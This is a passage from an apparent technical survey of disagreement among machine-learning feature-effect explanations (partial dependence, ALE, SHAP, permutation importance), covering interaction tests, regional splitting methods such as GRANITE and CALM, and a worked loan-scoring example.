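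Heiß and colleagues tested this on three simulated datasets with samples of 1,250 and 10,000. They trained boosted trees and additive models with pairwise interactions, with one version of each tuned well and another set up to overfit. They repeated everything 30 times. They computed the curves on the training data, on a holdout set of 20 percent of the data, and by cross-validation, which averages the holdout curves of five models.

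The table shows some of their results for x₁ in boosted-tree models with samples of 1,250. In the first two rows, the true function is x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ and the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.9. In the last two, the features are independent and x₁ interacts with x₂.

| Result for x₁ | Training data | Holdout data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of PD, tuned model | 0.281 | 0.301 | 0.295 |
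| Squared error of ALE, tuned model | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| Variance of PD, overfitted model | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
| Variance of ALE, overfitted model | 1.02 | 4.66 | 0.66 |

Heiß and colleagues consider training data safe for PD and ALE curves, and recommend cross-validation if the model may be overfitted. Holdout data are preferable in theory, because the model has not been fitted to them. But the study found that any bias from using the training data was negligible, even for overfitted models, and that the smaller size of the holdout sample hurt the estimates more.

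Nearly all of the PD error in the first row is bias, which is a larger problem than the choice of data. With a sample of 10,000, the squared error on holdout data was still 0.18. The likely cause is extrapolation, since the true PD curve depends on combinations of x₁ and x₂ that occur too rarely for the trees to learn. When features are strongly correlated, a gap between the PD and ALE curves may therefore be partly an error in the PD curve that averaging over more observations does not remove.

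Estimation variance also reveals when a model has learned interactions that don't exist. In the dataset with independent features, x₄ has a purely linear effect on the outcome, but the estimation variance of its PD curve was 0.0029 in the overfitted model, the same as for x₁, and 0.0001 in the tuned model. The overfitted model must have learned interactions for x₄ that the true function doesn't have.

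### PINT: a permutation test for interactions

To find out which features have interactions that go beyond noise, Herbinger and colleagues propose a procedure called PINT, for permutation-based interaction detection. It works with ICE curves, SHAP values or the local differences behind ALE curves:

1. Compute each feature's heterogeneity in the original model.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the observations. This removes any relationship between features and outcome but leaves the correlations between features intact.
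3. Train a new model on the shuffled data with the same settings, and compute each feature's heterogeneity again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 100 times.
5. For each feature, sort the 100 values from the shuffled data. At a significance level of 5 percent, the threshold is the 96th smallest.
6. Select every feature whose original heterogeneity exceeds its threshold.

This gives each feature its own threshold, which the H-statistic lacks. The price is training 100 additional models.

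The method of Friedman and Popescu keeps the main effects in its artificial data, whereas PINT removes them along with the interactions. Data without interactions can have many different main effects, but PINT covers only the case with none. For this reason, Herbinger and colleagues call PINT a detection procedure rather than a formal test.

They prove that the probability of selecting a feature without interactions is at most 5 percent plus an extra term. This term is zero if the learning algorithm is no more likely to fit spurious interactions for that feature in the real data than in the shuffled data. This is often plausible, because the algorithm can fit the real effects instead. They also prove that the probability of missing a real interaction goes to zero as the sample grows, if the algorithm learns a constant from shuffled data and captures at least part of the interaction from real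 data.

PINT's error rates were tested on simulated data with 500 observations of four independent features, where the outcome was βx₁x₂ plus noise. PINT was run 1,000 times for each of 13 values of β. With β = 0, it selected each feature about 5 percent of the time, as intended. As β increased, it came to select x₁ and x₂ almost every time, and the false detections of x₃ and x₄ fell to zero.

PINT also did well in a test with a nearly redundant feature. The outcome was x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂, and x₃ was a noisy copy of x₂. In 30 repetitions with samples of 300 and 500, PINT never selected x₃ or the irrelevant x₄, and it almost always selected x₁ and x₂. The H-statistic was above zero even for x₄, and it was high enough for x₃ that some thresholds would have selected x₃.

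In other settings the false detection rate exceeded 5 percent. In one, the outcome was βx₁exp(x₂) plus noise, and x₃ was almost equal to exp(x₂). The simplest way for a model to fit these data is to multiply x₁ by x₃, so PINT often selected x₃. This counts as a false detection because x₃ was not used to generate the outcome, but it may be correct for the model, since explanations for x₃ would disagree if the model used that product. In another setting, the effects were nonlinear and x₂ and x₃ had a correlation of about 0.9. The false detection rate there was particularly high with ICE curves, which Herbinger and colleagues attribute to extrapolation. With linear main effects and the same correlation, the rate never exceeded 5 percent.

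If a model has learned a weak interaction from noise, PINT should usually leave the feature out, even though the model's pure and full effects still differ. PINT helps to decide whether a disagreement is worth investigating, and the distances measure its size.

On real data, the number of features PINT selected varied widely. In a random forest trained on the bike rental data, PINT with ALE selected only two of the ten features, the hour and the working day, and the p-values of the others were close to 1. In a model of reoffending risk, it selected all five features. For a spam filter with 57 features, Herbinger and colleagues first dropped those whose ICE curves were nearly parallel, which left 30, and PINT then selected 12.

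A feature with a p-value close to 1 can still be relevant to the disagreement. PINT left out temperature, among other features, in the bike data. But when Herbinger and colleagues also grouped the observations by temperature, the heterogeneity of the hour's effect fell by a further 15 percent.

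## Splitting the data into regions where explanations agree

If interactions make explanations disagree, one remedy is to explain the model separately in parts of the data where it has few interactions. Take the running model, f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, and keep only the observations with X₂ = 1. The product is then just 3X₁, so the model becomes

f = 3X₁ + X₃ + 2X₄,

which is additive. Every ICE curve for X₁ has a slope of 3, and so does the PD curve. Among the observations with X₂ = −1, all these slopes are −3. The PD curve for the whole dataset was flat and matched none of the individual curves, while each regional PD curve matches all the curves in its region.

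### What changes inside a region

A regional explanation fills in unknown features only with values from the same region. For an observation with X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 1, marginal perturbation gives these effects:

| Reference data | X₁, pure | X₁, partial | X₁, full | X₂, pure | X₂, partial | X₂, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All observations | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Only those with X₂ = 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

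X₂ has no effect inside the region because it has the same value for every observation there. It still matters to the model, since it determines which region an observation belongs to. A report of regional effects therefore has to include the regions.

Splitting can also remove disagreement caused by correlation. X₄ depends on X₃, so its marginal and conditional effects differ. Among the observations with X₃ = 1, X₄ is independent of the other features, so both kinds of perturbation give it an effect of 2(x₄ − 1). We need four regions to remove both causes of disagreement, one for each combination of X₂ and X₃ values.

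Each effect is now measured relative to the average prediction in its own region rather than in the whole dataset. For an observation with X₃ = X₄ = 1, X₄ had a marginal effect of 2 in the whole dataset but has an effect of 0 in the observation's region, where the average value of X₄ is 1. Effects from different regions are therefore not directly comparable.

To match the regional PD curves, SHAP values need to be recomputed with reference data from each region, not just regrouped from an existing plot. In the running model, the original SHAP values of X₁ for observations with X₂ = 1 lie on a line with slope 1.5, while the regional PD curve has slope 3. Recomputing them within the region raises their slope to 3. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger and colleagues recommend recomputing SHAP values after each split, although this takes longer.

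Splitting reduces an interaction by reducing the variation of the features involved. Suppose a model contains the term b₁₂x₁x₂, and within a region the two features are independent with variances s₁² and s₂². The interaction then has variance b₁₂²s₁²s₂² in that region. A single split on x₂ reduces s₂² to zero if x₂ has only two values, but only makes it smaller if x₂ is continuous.

### How the algorithm finds the regions

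We usually don't know in advance which features to split on. Most methods look for the regions with a decision tree, which repeatedly divides the data in two according to whether one feature is above or below a threshold. An ordinary regression tree chooses thresholds that make the outcomes in each part similar. The trees here choose thresholds that make two explanations similar. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues proceed as follows:

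1. Choose two explanations to bring together, such as ICE and PD curves.
2. Draw a sample of N observations. For each feature i and each pair of observations, compute the prediction with feature i from one observation and all other features from the other. This gives one N × N table per feature.
3. For each feature, choose up to 39 candidate thresholds.
4. For each threshold, divide the sample in two, recompute both explanations in each part and add up the remaining disagreement.
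5. Keep the split with the least remaining disagreement, and repeat steps 3 to 5 in both parts.
6. Stop when the tree reaches its maximum depth, when a part has fewer than 40 observations or when its disagreement is below 0.05.
7. Working back from the ends of the tree, undo every split that reduces disagreement by too little to justify the extra regions. The default penalty is 0.05 per region.

The tables from step 2 save most of the computation. Averaging a row of the table for feature i gives the prediction when only feature i is known, and averaging a column gives the prediction when everything except i is known. These averages and the ordinary predictions are all the payoffs needed to compute pure and full effects. For a regional explanation, we average only the entries whose observations both lie in the region, so testing a split requires no new predictions.

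In the running model, the full–pure distance is 18 before any split. These are the distances after four possible first splits, averaged over all observations:

| Split | Remaining distance |
|---|---|
| X₂ at 0 | 0 |
| X₁ at 0 | 6.5 |
| X₃ at 0 | 18 |
| X₄ at 0 | 18 |

The algorithm would split on X₂. Splitting on X₁ helps somewhat because X₁ varies less within each half, but the effect of X₁ still changes sign with X₂. Splitting on X₃ or X₄ doesn't help because neither interacts with another feature.

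For N observations and d features, the tables need d × N² predictions. With 1,000 observations and ten features, that is 10 million predictions, or 80 megabytes at eight bytes each. For all of the roughly 17,000 hours in the bike rental data, it would be 2.9 billion predictions and 23 gigabytes, so in practice people use a sample. In tests with 1,000 observations and up to 30 features, computing the tables never took more than ten seconds. The time to find the regions grows with the square of both the number of observations and the number of features, and in theory doubles with each additional level of the tree.

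GRANITE can also compare partial effects, but this requires computing many more payoffs. Herbinger and colleagues instead reduce the gap between full and pure effects and rely on this to bring partial effects closer as well.

### Which gap each method reduces

The oldest of these methods, VINE (2019), first groups ICE curves with similar slopes, then fits a decision tree to describe the groups. Groups formed this way may not correspond to any simple rule about the features. CohEx (2025) does something similar with SHAP values.

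REPID (2022) grows a tree directly from the ICE curves of one feature, so each region has a simple description. Its drawback is that the regions usually differ from feature to feature. GADGET extends the method to several features at once and works with ICE curves, SHAP values and the local slopes behind ALE curves. The user chooses which features to explain and which the tree may split on.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that if GADGET may split on every feature that interacts with the explained ones, it eventually removes all differences between individual effects. This can take a very large number of regions, and they note that one would rarely want to continue that far. In their simulation where the effect of x₁ reversed abruptly at x₃ = 0, a single split at x₃ = −0.003 removed 99 percent of the heterogeneity.

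Laberge and colleagues' method, FD-Trees, starts from the functional decomposition and grows one tree for partial dependence, SHAP and PFI together. The tree splits only on the features with the strongest interactions, which for the bike data were hour, working day, year and temperature. Laberge and colleagues also prove that GADGET's criterion for ICE curves measures lack of additivity. A GADGET tree grown for partial dependence curves can therefore also reduce disagreement between SHAP and PFI.

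Transformation trees (2023) address correlation instead of interactions. They split the data into regions where a feature's distribution depends as little as possible on the other features. According to Herbinger and colleagues, this directly reduces the gap between conditional and permutation importance. The gap between the M-plot and the PD curve disappears if the feature becomes fully independent of the others in each region, although the method does not target that gap.

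GRANITE covers all these cases and adds global importance scores and groups of features. In 2026, *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* introduced CALM, which uses GADGET's criterion to build a new predictive model instead of explaining an existing one.

| Method | Gap it reduces | Same regions for all features? |
|---|---|---|
| VINE | full–pure (slopes of ICE and PD curves) | no |
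| CohEx | partial–pure (SHAP values and their average) | yes |
| REPID | full–pure (ICE and PD curves) | no |
| GADGET | full–pure or partial–pure | yes |
| FD-Trees | any two of pure, partial and full | yes |
| Transformation trees | conditional–marginal | no |
| GRANITE | any of the above, also for global scores and groups | yes |
| CALM | full–pure (ICE and PD curves) | no |

### Smaller regions shrink the distances anyway

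The success of these methods is hard to measure because the distance between two explanations tends to shrink in a small region, even if their relative disagreement stays the same. Effects are relative to the average prediction, and most predictions in a small region are close to that average, so both explanations tend to have smaller values.

Almost any division also helps for a less artificial reason. A smooth function is nearly linear in a small enough region, and linear functions have no interactions. Enough regions, even randomly chosen ones, would therefore bring the explanations close to agreement, so a good method has to achieve this with few regions.

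Laberge and colleagues therefore compared FD-Trees with two controls. The first, a tree with random splits, consistently reduced disagreement. The second was CART, an ordinary regression tree, fitted to the model's predictions. CART makes the predictions within each region as similar as possible, so it directly minimises the size of the explanations.

The experiment used six datasets, with a random forest and a boosted-tree model trained on each using five random seeds. Each of these 60 models had nine FD-Trees, one for each combination of three criteria and maximum depths of 1, 2 and 3. Each of the 540 trees was based on a sample of 600 observations. CART produced by far the smallest explanations, but the FD-Trees reduced disagreement more than either control, and the differences were statistically significant. This is good evidence that FD-Trees find regions with fewer interactions and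 don't just make the explanations smaller.

The choice of splitting criterion mattered less. Laberge and colleagues compared the cost of exclusion, GADGET's criterion and the distance between PD and PFI in 12 tests, one for local and one for global explanations on each of six datasets. The criteria did not differ significantly in five tests. In the other seven, the PD–PFI distance left the least disagreement.

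In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues measured how much disagreement remained after splitting the bike rental data into regions. They used boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest, each with five random seeds. They found the regions on training data and measured the disagreement on test data, to guard against regions that fit only one sample. The table gives the range of averages over the three kinds of model, as a percentage of the disagreement without any split.

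| Explanations compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and PD | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| PFI and pure loss-based score | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| M-plot and PD | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| CFI and PFI | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

These reductions are large, but Herbinger and colleagues report no random or CART trees for comparison. Some of the reduction probably comes from the smaller regions alone, and the table can't show how much. The FD-Tree experiments, which included the same dataset and had controls, suggest that smaller regions don't explain all of it. But those experiments covered only disagreement from interactions, so there is no such evidence for the last two rows, which concern correlation.

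### Bike rentals on working days and days off

Every FD-Tree that Laberge and colleagues grew on the bike data split first on whether the day was a working day, a feature whose global importance depends heavily on the explanation method. After this split, the curves for the hour show predicted rentals peaking during the morning and evening rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on days off.

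The later splits differed between trees. One tree with four regions also separated the early morning from the rest of the day, at 6 am on working days and 9 am on days off. Temperature had almost no effect on predicted rentals in the early morning but a considerable effect later in the day, which was stronger on days off than on working days.

GRANITE found three similar regions for a boosted-tree model. All the curves were nearly flat in the early morning of working days, which the global plots had hidden. Feature importance also differed between regions. Temperature was more important than the year on days off after the early morning, but the year was more important on working days.

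The working-day feature also shows how splitting can resolve a disagreement caused by correlation. PFI ranked it second, while CFI gave it no importance, because the day of the week and the holiday feature together determine whether a day is a working day. The model uses the working-day feature but could get the same information from the other two. GRANITE split on the working-day feature, and within the resulting regions both scores gave it no importance. As with X₂ in the running model, the feature still matters, because the model behaves very differently on the two kinds of day.

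GRANITE needed different regions to make M-plots and PD curves agree. It separated early from daytime hours and cold from warm temperatures, and the curves for temperature and humidity then agreed closely. Removing both causes of disagreement at once would require combining such splits, and Herbinger and colleagues warn that full agreement may take many regions.

### Married and unmarried people in the income data

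The Adult income dataset contains demographic data on Americans, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Every FD-Tree for a random forest trained on this dataset split first on the feature "relationship", which separated husbands and wives from everyone else. This is roughly a split between married and unmarried people. A separate feature for marital status carries much of the same information.

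The PD curves for age and education summarized the SHAP values poorly before the split and were much closer to them after it. Being young lowered the predicted chance of a high income for both married and unmarried people, but more for married people. Being old lowered it for married people and raised it for unmarried people.

Each effect compares a person with others in the same group. A negative effect of old age for a married person means that the model predicts a lower chance than for the average married person, but not necessarily lower than for an unmarried person of the same age.

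The first splits were similarly clear in other datasets. In data on Taiwanese credit card customers, a late payment in August raised the predicted risk of default for customers who had paid on time in September, but lowered it for those who had not. For California house prices, a tree divided the state by latitude and longitude into four regions, with Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and San Jose each in a different one.

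In a bank's marketing data, by contrast, PD curves remained poor summaries of the SHAP values in some regions even after three levels of splits. Laberge and colleagues suggest it may be safer not to explain the model in those regions.

### Smooth interactions need many regions

Splitting the data into regions works best when a feature's effect changes abruptly, as it does between working days and days off. If the effect changes gradually, no single threshold separates one kind from another.

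Take F = x₁x₂, with independent features that are uniform between −1 and 1. The slope of each ICE curve for x₁ is x₂, so every slope from −1 to 1 occurs. Suppose we cut the range of x₂ into k equal parts:

1. Each part has width 2/k. A uniform feature on an interval of width w has variance w²/12, so x₂ has variance (2/k)²/12 = 1/(3k²) in each part.
2. The variance of x₁ is still 1/3, so the interaction has variance 1/3 × 1/(3k²) = 1/(9k²).
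3. Without any cut, the variance is 1/9. The share that remains is therefore 1/k².

The full–pure, partial–pure and full–partial distances are all proportional to this variance, so each falls to 1/k² of its original value.

| Parts | Slopes of the regional PD curves for x₁ | Disagreement left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.5 | 25% |
| 4 | −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | 6.25% |
| 10 | −0.9, −0.7, …, 0.9 | 1% |

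Cutting x₁ as well doesn't help. If we cut both features in half, we get four regions and each variance falls to a quarter, so the product of the variances falls to 1/16, the same as from cutting only x₂ into four parts.

One such interaction takes a manageable number of regions, but the number grows quickly with more interactions. For x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆, reducing the disagreement to 1 percent of its original size requires splitting one feature from each pair into ten parts. If all features share the same regions, this gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 regions. Splitting one feature from each pair in half gives only eight regions but leaves 25 percent of the disagreement.

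The robot arm dataset kin8nm comes close to this situation. It has eight features, each the angle of a joint, and nearly all of them interact. Laberge and colleagues grew a tree with eight regions and still found disagreement about the importance of some angles. A reader already has 64 curves to look at with eight regions and eight features.

### Allowing interactions between pairs

One way to need fewer regions is to leave pairwise interactions in place, because we can still plot them. The tree then removes only interactions among three or more features. Herbinger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that equals

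x₁ + 0.7x₁x₂ if x₃ ≥ 0, and −x₁ + 0.7x₁x₄ if x₃ < 0.

GRANITE split a sample of 2,000 observations once, at x₃ = 0. Each region then has one main effect and one pairwise interaction, which we can report directly. To get regions without interactions, we would also have to split on x₁, x₂ or x₄, and the smooth products would still never disappear completely.

For the bike rental model, one split on the working-day feature was enough. A plot for each region then showed how the effect of temperature changed with the hour. The effect was weaker in the morning and at night, and stronger in the afternoon on days off and at commuting times on working days.

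On kin8nm, the number of regions fell from eight to four. The interaction between the fifth and eighth joints had opposite signs in two of these regions, which shows that it depends on at least one other joint. In the other two, the pure and full versions of this interaction still disagreed strongly. Fewer regions don't necessarily mean fewer plots to read, since eight features form 28 pairs and each pair can need its own plot in every region.

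### Separate regions for each feature

With a shared tree, a split that helps one feature also divides the data for all the others. In the bike data, humidity hardly interacts with anything, but a shared tree would still give it separate curves for working days and days off. CALM avoids this by growing a separate tree for each feature. For the three products above, we would need ten curves for each of the six features, or 60 in total, instead of 1,000 regions.

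CALM predicts by adding up one curve value per feature, and the other features determine which curve applies. Building the model starts with training an accurate reference model, by default boosted trees. The algorithm then grows trees of depth at most 2 for the features with the most heterogeneous effects. Two interacting features usually produce two trees that capture the same interaction, so the algorithm keeps only the trees that clearly improve the approximation of the reference model. Finally, it fits the curves to the original data.

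Across 24 datasets, CALM was never less accurate than an additive model and was more accurate on 11. Where it was more accurate, it typically closed about a third of the accuracy gap between the additive model and boosted trees, using about eight additional curves on average. Compared with a model that also has surfaces for pairs of features, CALM was less accurate on 11 datasets and more accurate on only one.

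One simulation tested a smooth interaction, log|x₂| × sin(πx₃/2). The additive model explained 53 percent of the variance. CALM split x₃ into four ranges and explained 96 percent, compared with 97 percent for the model with pairwise surfaces. CALM left unexplained about 9 percent of the variance that the additive model had missed. This is not far from the 1/16, or about 6 percent, that remains when a simple product is split into four equal parts.

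### Describing an interaction instead of cutting it up

*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) does not use regions. Its motivating example is a model that predicts power consumption from the hour, the temperature and whether it is a weekend. REPID works well when the effect of the hour depends only on whether it is a weekend. When that effect also depends smoothly on temperature, REPID's regional curves no longer represent the individual curves well.

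SAILS starts from the local slopes behind an ALE curve. At a fixed value of x₁, these slopes differ only because x₁ interacts with other features. If F = x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, for example, the slope is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂, which varies only with x₂ once x₁ is fixed. SAILS divides the range of x₁ into intervals and fits an additive model to the slopes in each interval, with the other features as inputs. The fitted curve for x₂ shows how x₂ changes the effect of x₁.

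If this curve is the same in every interval, the interaction is linear in x₁ and one plot describes it completely. This is the case for x₁x₂, where a single straight line replaces the ten regions needed to remove 99 percent of the disagreement. If the curves have the same shape but different heights, the interaction is a product of two single-feature functions, and one curve is still enough to show the shape. Otherwise, SAILS draws a separate curve for each interval.

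In simulations with independent features and only pairwise interactions, SAILS classified every interaction correctly. Strong correlations made products harder to recognise, and interactions among three or more features distorted the results more. In a model of electricity use in the Moroccan city of Tetouan, all six other features interacted with solar radiation, and none of these interactions was linear. High radiation raised predicted consumption when temperatures were high, probably because of air conditioning.

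SAILS shows why pure and full effects differ rather than making them agree. This may be more useful when an effect changes gradually and any boundary between regions would be arbitrary.

### Greedy splitting

Tree algorithms are greedy, which means that they choose the best split at each step without considering later ones. This can go wrong when two splits help only in combination. Suppose the interaction is 3X₁X₂X₃, where X₁ is standard normal, X₂ and X₃ are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and all three are independent. Splitting on X₂ and then on X₃ makes the model additive. But whether the first split looks worthwhile depends on the criterion:

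| Criterion | No split | After X₂ | After X₂ and X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full–pure distance | 27 | 18 | 0 |
| Cost of exclusion | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Partial–pure distance | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |

The first split turns an interaction among three features into one between two, with the same variance. The full–pure distance falls because it includes this variance once for each feature in the interaction. The partial–pure distance rises because it divides the variance by the number of features in the interaction, so a greedy algorithm that minimizes this distance would avoid the split. This may be one reason the PD–PFI distance, which is a full–pure distance, did best in the experiments of Laberge and colleagues.

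FD-Trees never revise a split. GRANITE can undo one if the splits below it don't help enough, but it doesn't then try a different split. Laberge and colleagues suggest searching several steps ahead, which would take more time.

The regions can also depend on the sample. Laberge and colleagues grew each tree on ten different samples. The first split was extremely stable for the income and bike data, but needed more observations to stabilize for the other datasets. They consider 600 observations reasonable overall, though kin8nm could use more. CALM's trees were fairly stable too. When the model was refitted on five overlapping parts of the data, the whole tree was the same in all five versions for 71 percent of the features.

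### Jumps at the borders

If a tree splits on the plotted feature, the curve can jump at the split. Suppose the model is F = x₁, with x₁ uniform between −1 and 1, and we split at 0. The average prediction is −0.5 in the lower half and 0.5 in the upper half. Subtracting these averages gives the curve x₁ + 0.5 in the lower half and x₁ − 0.5 in the upper half. The plotted effect therefore drops from 0.5 to −0.5 at the split, although the model's prediction doesn't jump there.

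Laberge and colleagues warn against interpreting such jumps as properties of the model. The jumps appear in the bike data because the tree splits on the hour, so each piece of the curve for the hour uses different reference data.

With CALM, the jumps are real changes in the prediction, because the regions are part of the model. The feature's own curve may not show them. In the bike data, the curves for temperature and year change between 6 and 7 am, so moving the hour from 6 to 7 changes the prediction by the difference in the hour's curve plus an extra jump of 36 to 334 rentals, depending on the other features. CALM marks such borders with a dotted line and an arrow showing the direction of the jump.

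### The cost to the reader

Regional explanations take more effort to understand than global ones. A reader has to learn how the regions are defined and then study a separate set of curves or ranking for each. For ten features and eight regions, that means up to 80 curves instead of ten. Laberge and colleagues accept this extra effort as necessary for a faithful explanation.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports a small user study in which 25 people answered questions about how changing the hour would affect predicted bike rentals. They answered 54 percent correctly with CALM's regional curves and 34 percent with a main-effect curve and heatmaps of pairwise interactions. The study did not balance the order of the two formats, so practice may explain part of the difference. Even with the regional curves, people got almost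 half of the questions about this single feature wrong.

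## Which explanation to report when they disagree

When explanations of the same prediction conflict, people often choose between them by habit or intuition. Krishna and colleagues observed this in a 2022 online study of 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each participant compared five pairs of explanations of predictions by a neural network that rated criminal defendants as having a high or low risk of reoffending. Each pair came from two different methods. In 68 percent of their answers, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This figure doesn't show how common disagreement is, because the researchers picked pairs with varying levels of agreement.

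Participants chose KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, in 67 percent of the conflicts involving it, and gradient × input in only 7 percent. Their main reasons were that one method had better theory or was more recent (33 percent), that one explanation matched their intuition (32 percent), and that SHAP and LIME suit tabular data (23 percent). Matching intuition is a poor reason to choose an explanation, since one purpose of explaining a model is to find out whether it does something unexpected.

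Fourteen participants had run into such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation is to the model.

Measuring faithfulness may not show which explanation to report. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* includes a test on 50 predictions of medical insurance charges that replaced the highest-ranked features with values from other people. The prediction changed by $8,027 on average with SHAP's ranking, $7,971 with LIME's and $5,075 with a random one. SHAP and LIME were almost tied, yet they put roughly 15 percent of feature pairs in opposite orders.

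### Trusting explanations only where they agree

Laberge and colleagues argue that partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance are trustworthy only when they agree, because interactions among many features are inherently hard to interpret. On this view, disagreement means one number or curve per feature is too simple to describe the model, and the remedy is to look for regions of the input space where the explanations agree.

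This rule is too lenient for the additive model 101x₁ − 100x₂, whose marginal effects agree perfectly even when x₂ is a copy of x₁ and the huge opposite effects almost cancel. It is also too strict for an ICE curve, which correctly shows how one prediction responds to one feature, however many interactions the model has.

### Different questions, different answers

Fumagalli and colleagues treat pure, partial and full effects as different quantities, so a difference between them is not an error. The July 2026 survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed", because choosing a method means choosing which mathematical requirements it should satisfy. It cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a certain small set of intuitive requirements at once.

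The survey recommends three checks before anyone reports that two methods disagree:

1. Both methods should explain the same output, such as a probability or its log-odds, and use the same features.
2. Both should fill in unknown features in the same way, with the same baseline or reference data.
3. The difference should be larger than the sampling error, which one can estimate by rerunning each method with more samples.

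A pure effect and a full effect can both pass all three checks and still differ, so we also need to check how each method counts interactions.

People can use this position to defend almost any explanation. If every method answers some question correctly, a lender can pick the most flattering result and then find a question to fit it. The lender therefore has to settle on the question before choosing an explanation.

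### Showing the interactions

In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) object to any explanation that gives only one number per feature. They trained a random forest to predict who survived the Titanic. It predicted a 96 percent chance of survival for a two-year-old boy in second class. They explained this prediction with SHAP, LIME and Break Down, which introduces the features in one fixed order and records how much each changes the prediction.

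| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Break Down (sex, class, age) | Break Down (sex, age, class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.16 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Sex | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Class | −0.03 | 0.24 | −0.07 | 0.48 |

LIME and SHAP give opposite signs for every feature. The two Break Down results show why a single number is inadequate. Travelling in second class lowers the prediction by 7 percentage points if we don't yet know the boy's age, but raises it by 48 points if we do.

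The iBreakDown method treats age and class as a pair and assigns them 53.5 points together. The contributions must still add up to the same total of 55.6, which leaves about 2 points for sex, compared with −19 before. The order of the features therefore still matters, and showing one interaction has not removed the disagreement about the contribution of sex.

Gosiewska and Biecek also ran iBreakDown on 5,600 predictions from 28 datasets. They report that about 71 percent of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to 36 percent. The share was about half for random forests and 15 percent for boosted trees of depth 1, which they describe as additive. They attribute the interactions in these depth-1 models to correlated features. A likelier cause is that such classifiers are additive in log-odds but not in probabilities.

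Hiabu and colleagues argue that, when features are correlated, local explanations are meaningful only if they specify every interaction. For many models, that would require far more terms than a reader could use.

### Treating disagreement as a warning

Some researchers deal with conflicting explanations by averaging the importance ranks or reporting only the features on which the methods agree. Laberge and colleagues criticise both approaches because neither involves finding out why the methods disagree. If an explanation has to cover the whole dataset, they recommend showing the importance scores from partial dependence, SHAP and permutation side by side. They also acknowledge that they assume more agreement is better, whereas other researchers have used disagreement to detect irregularities in a model or its data.

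Averaging the effects can hide a disagreement that the user needs to know about. If a feature has a pure effect of 1 and a full effect of −1, the average is 0, so the feature appears not to matter.

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, instead let developers control the amount of disagreement during training. This changes the model itself, so the agreement is real, but the model may lose interactions it needs to predict accurately.

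### A loan applicant and a regulator

Suppose a lender's model computes

score = 650 + 2x(1 − d) − 40d,

where x is income in thousands of dollars above the average, and d is 1 for applicants with heavy debts and 0 for everyone else. Half of the applicants have heavy debts, and for now debt is independent of income. An extra $1,000 of income adds 2 points for applicants without heavy debts and nothing for the others.

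One applicant has heavy debts, earns $10,000 less than average and has a score of 610. With marginal perturbation, the pure effect of income is −10, the SHAP value is −5 and the full effect is 0. The applicant asks what a $10,000 raise would do to the score. It would not change the score, as the applicant's ICE curve shows directly. The difference between two points on that curve is a full effect with the new income as the baseline.

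Showing the interaction makes the answer more useful. Paying off the debts would increase the score to 630, and also getting the raise would bring it to 650.

If the applicant instead asks why the score is 20 points below average, SHAP is a good choice because its values, −5 for income and −15 for debt, add up to that difference.

A regulator might ask how income affects the model's predictions across all applicants. The PD curve rises by 1 point per $1,000, but no applicant's prediction changes at that rate, so the report should also include the ICE curves or a separate curve for each debt group. A ranking by pure effects could be worse, because it can miss income's effect almost entirely, as in the California housing model.

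The regulator may want to know how scores differ between high and low earners as they are, including their different debts. Suppose 70 percent of applicants earning $10,000 below average have heavy debts, compared with 30 percent of those earning $10,000 above average. The M-plot rises from 616 to 652 between these incomes, while the PD curve rises from 620 to 640. The extra 16 points come from the difference in debts.

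| Question | Kind of effect | How to fill in features |
|---|---|---|
| What would this applicant's score be at another income? | full (ICE curve) | baseline: the new income |
| Why is this score below average? | partial (SHAP) | marginal |
| How does the model respond to income on average? | pure (PD curve), with ICE curves | marginal |
| How do scores differ between high and low earners? | pure (M-plot) | conditional |
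| How much do scores vary because of income, including its interactions? | full (total Sobol index) | marginal, if features are independent |

None of these answers predicts what would happen if the applicant actually got a raise. The ICE curve holds debts fixed, but a raise might let the applicant pay them off, and the score would then rise by 40 points instead of 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns against reading an attribution as the change in the prediction when a feature increases by one unit, a mistake it finds in published papers.

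A causal reading needs assumptions about how the features influence one another. A result by Hiabu and colleagues implies that the PD curve for income shows the average causal effect of income on the score if income doesn't influence the other features, though they may influence income. That assumption fails here if income affects debt. A claim about whether the applicant would repay the loan needs further assumptions, because the model's score may not reflect what causes people to repay.

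### What to state with an explanation

Fumagalli and colleagues reduce the choice of an explanation to four questions, and any report should state the answers:

- Does it explain one prediction or the model as a whole?
- Does it concern a single feature, a group of features or an interaction?
- Did the unknown features come from a baseline, the marginal distribution or the conditional distribution?
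- Does it count interactions not at all, in shares or in full?

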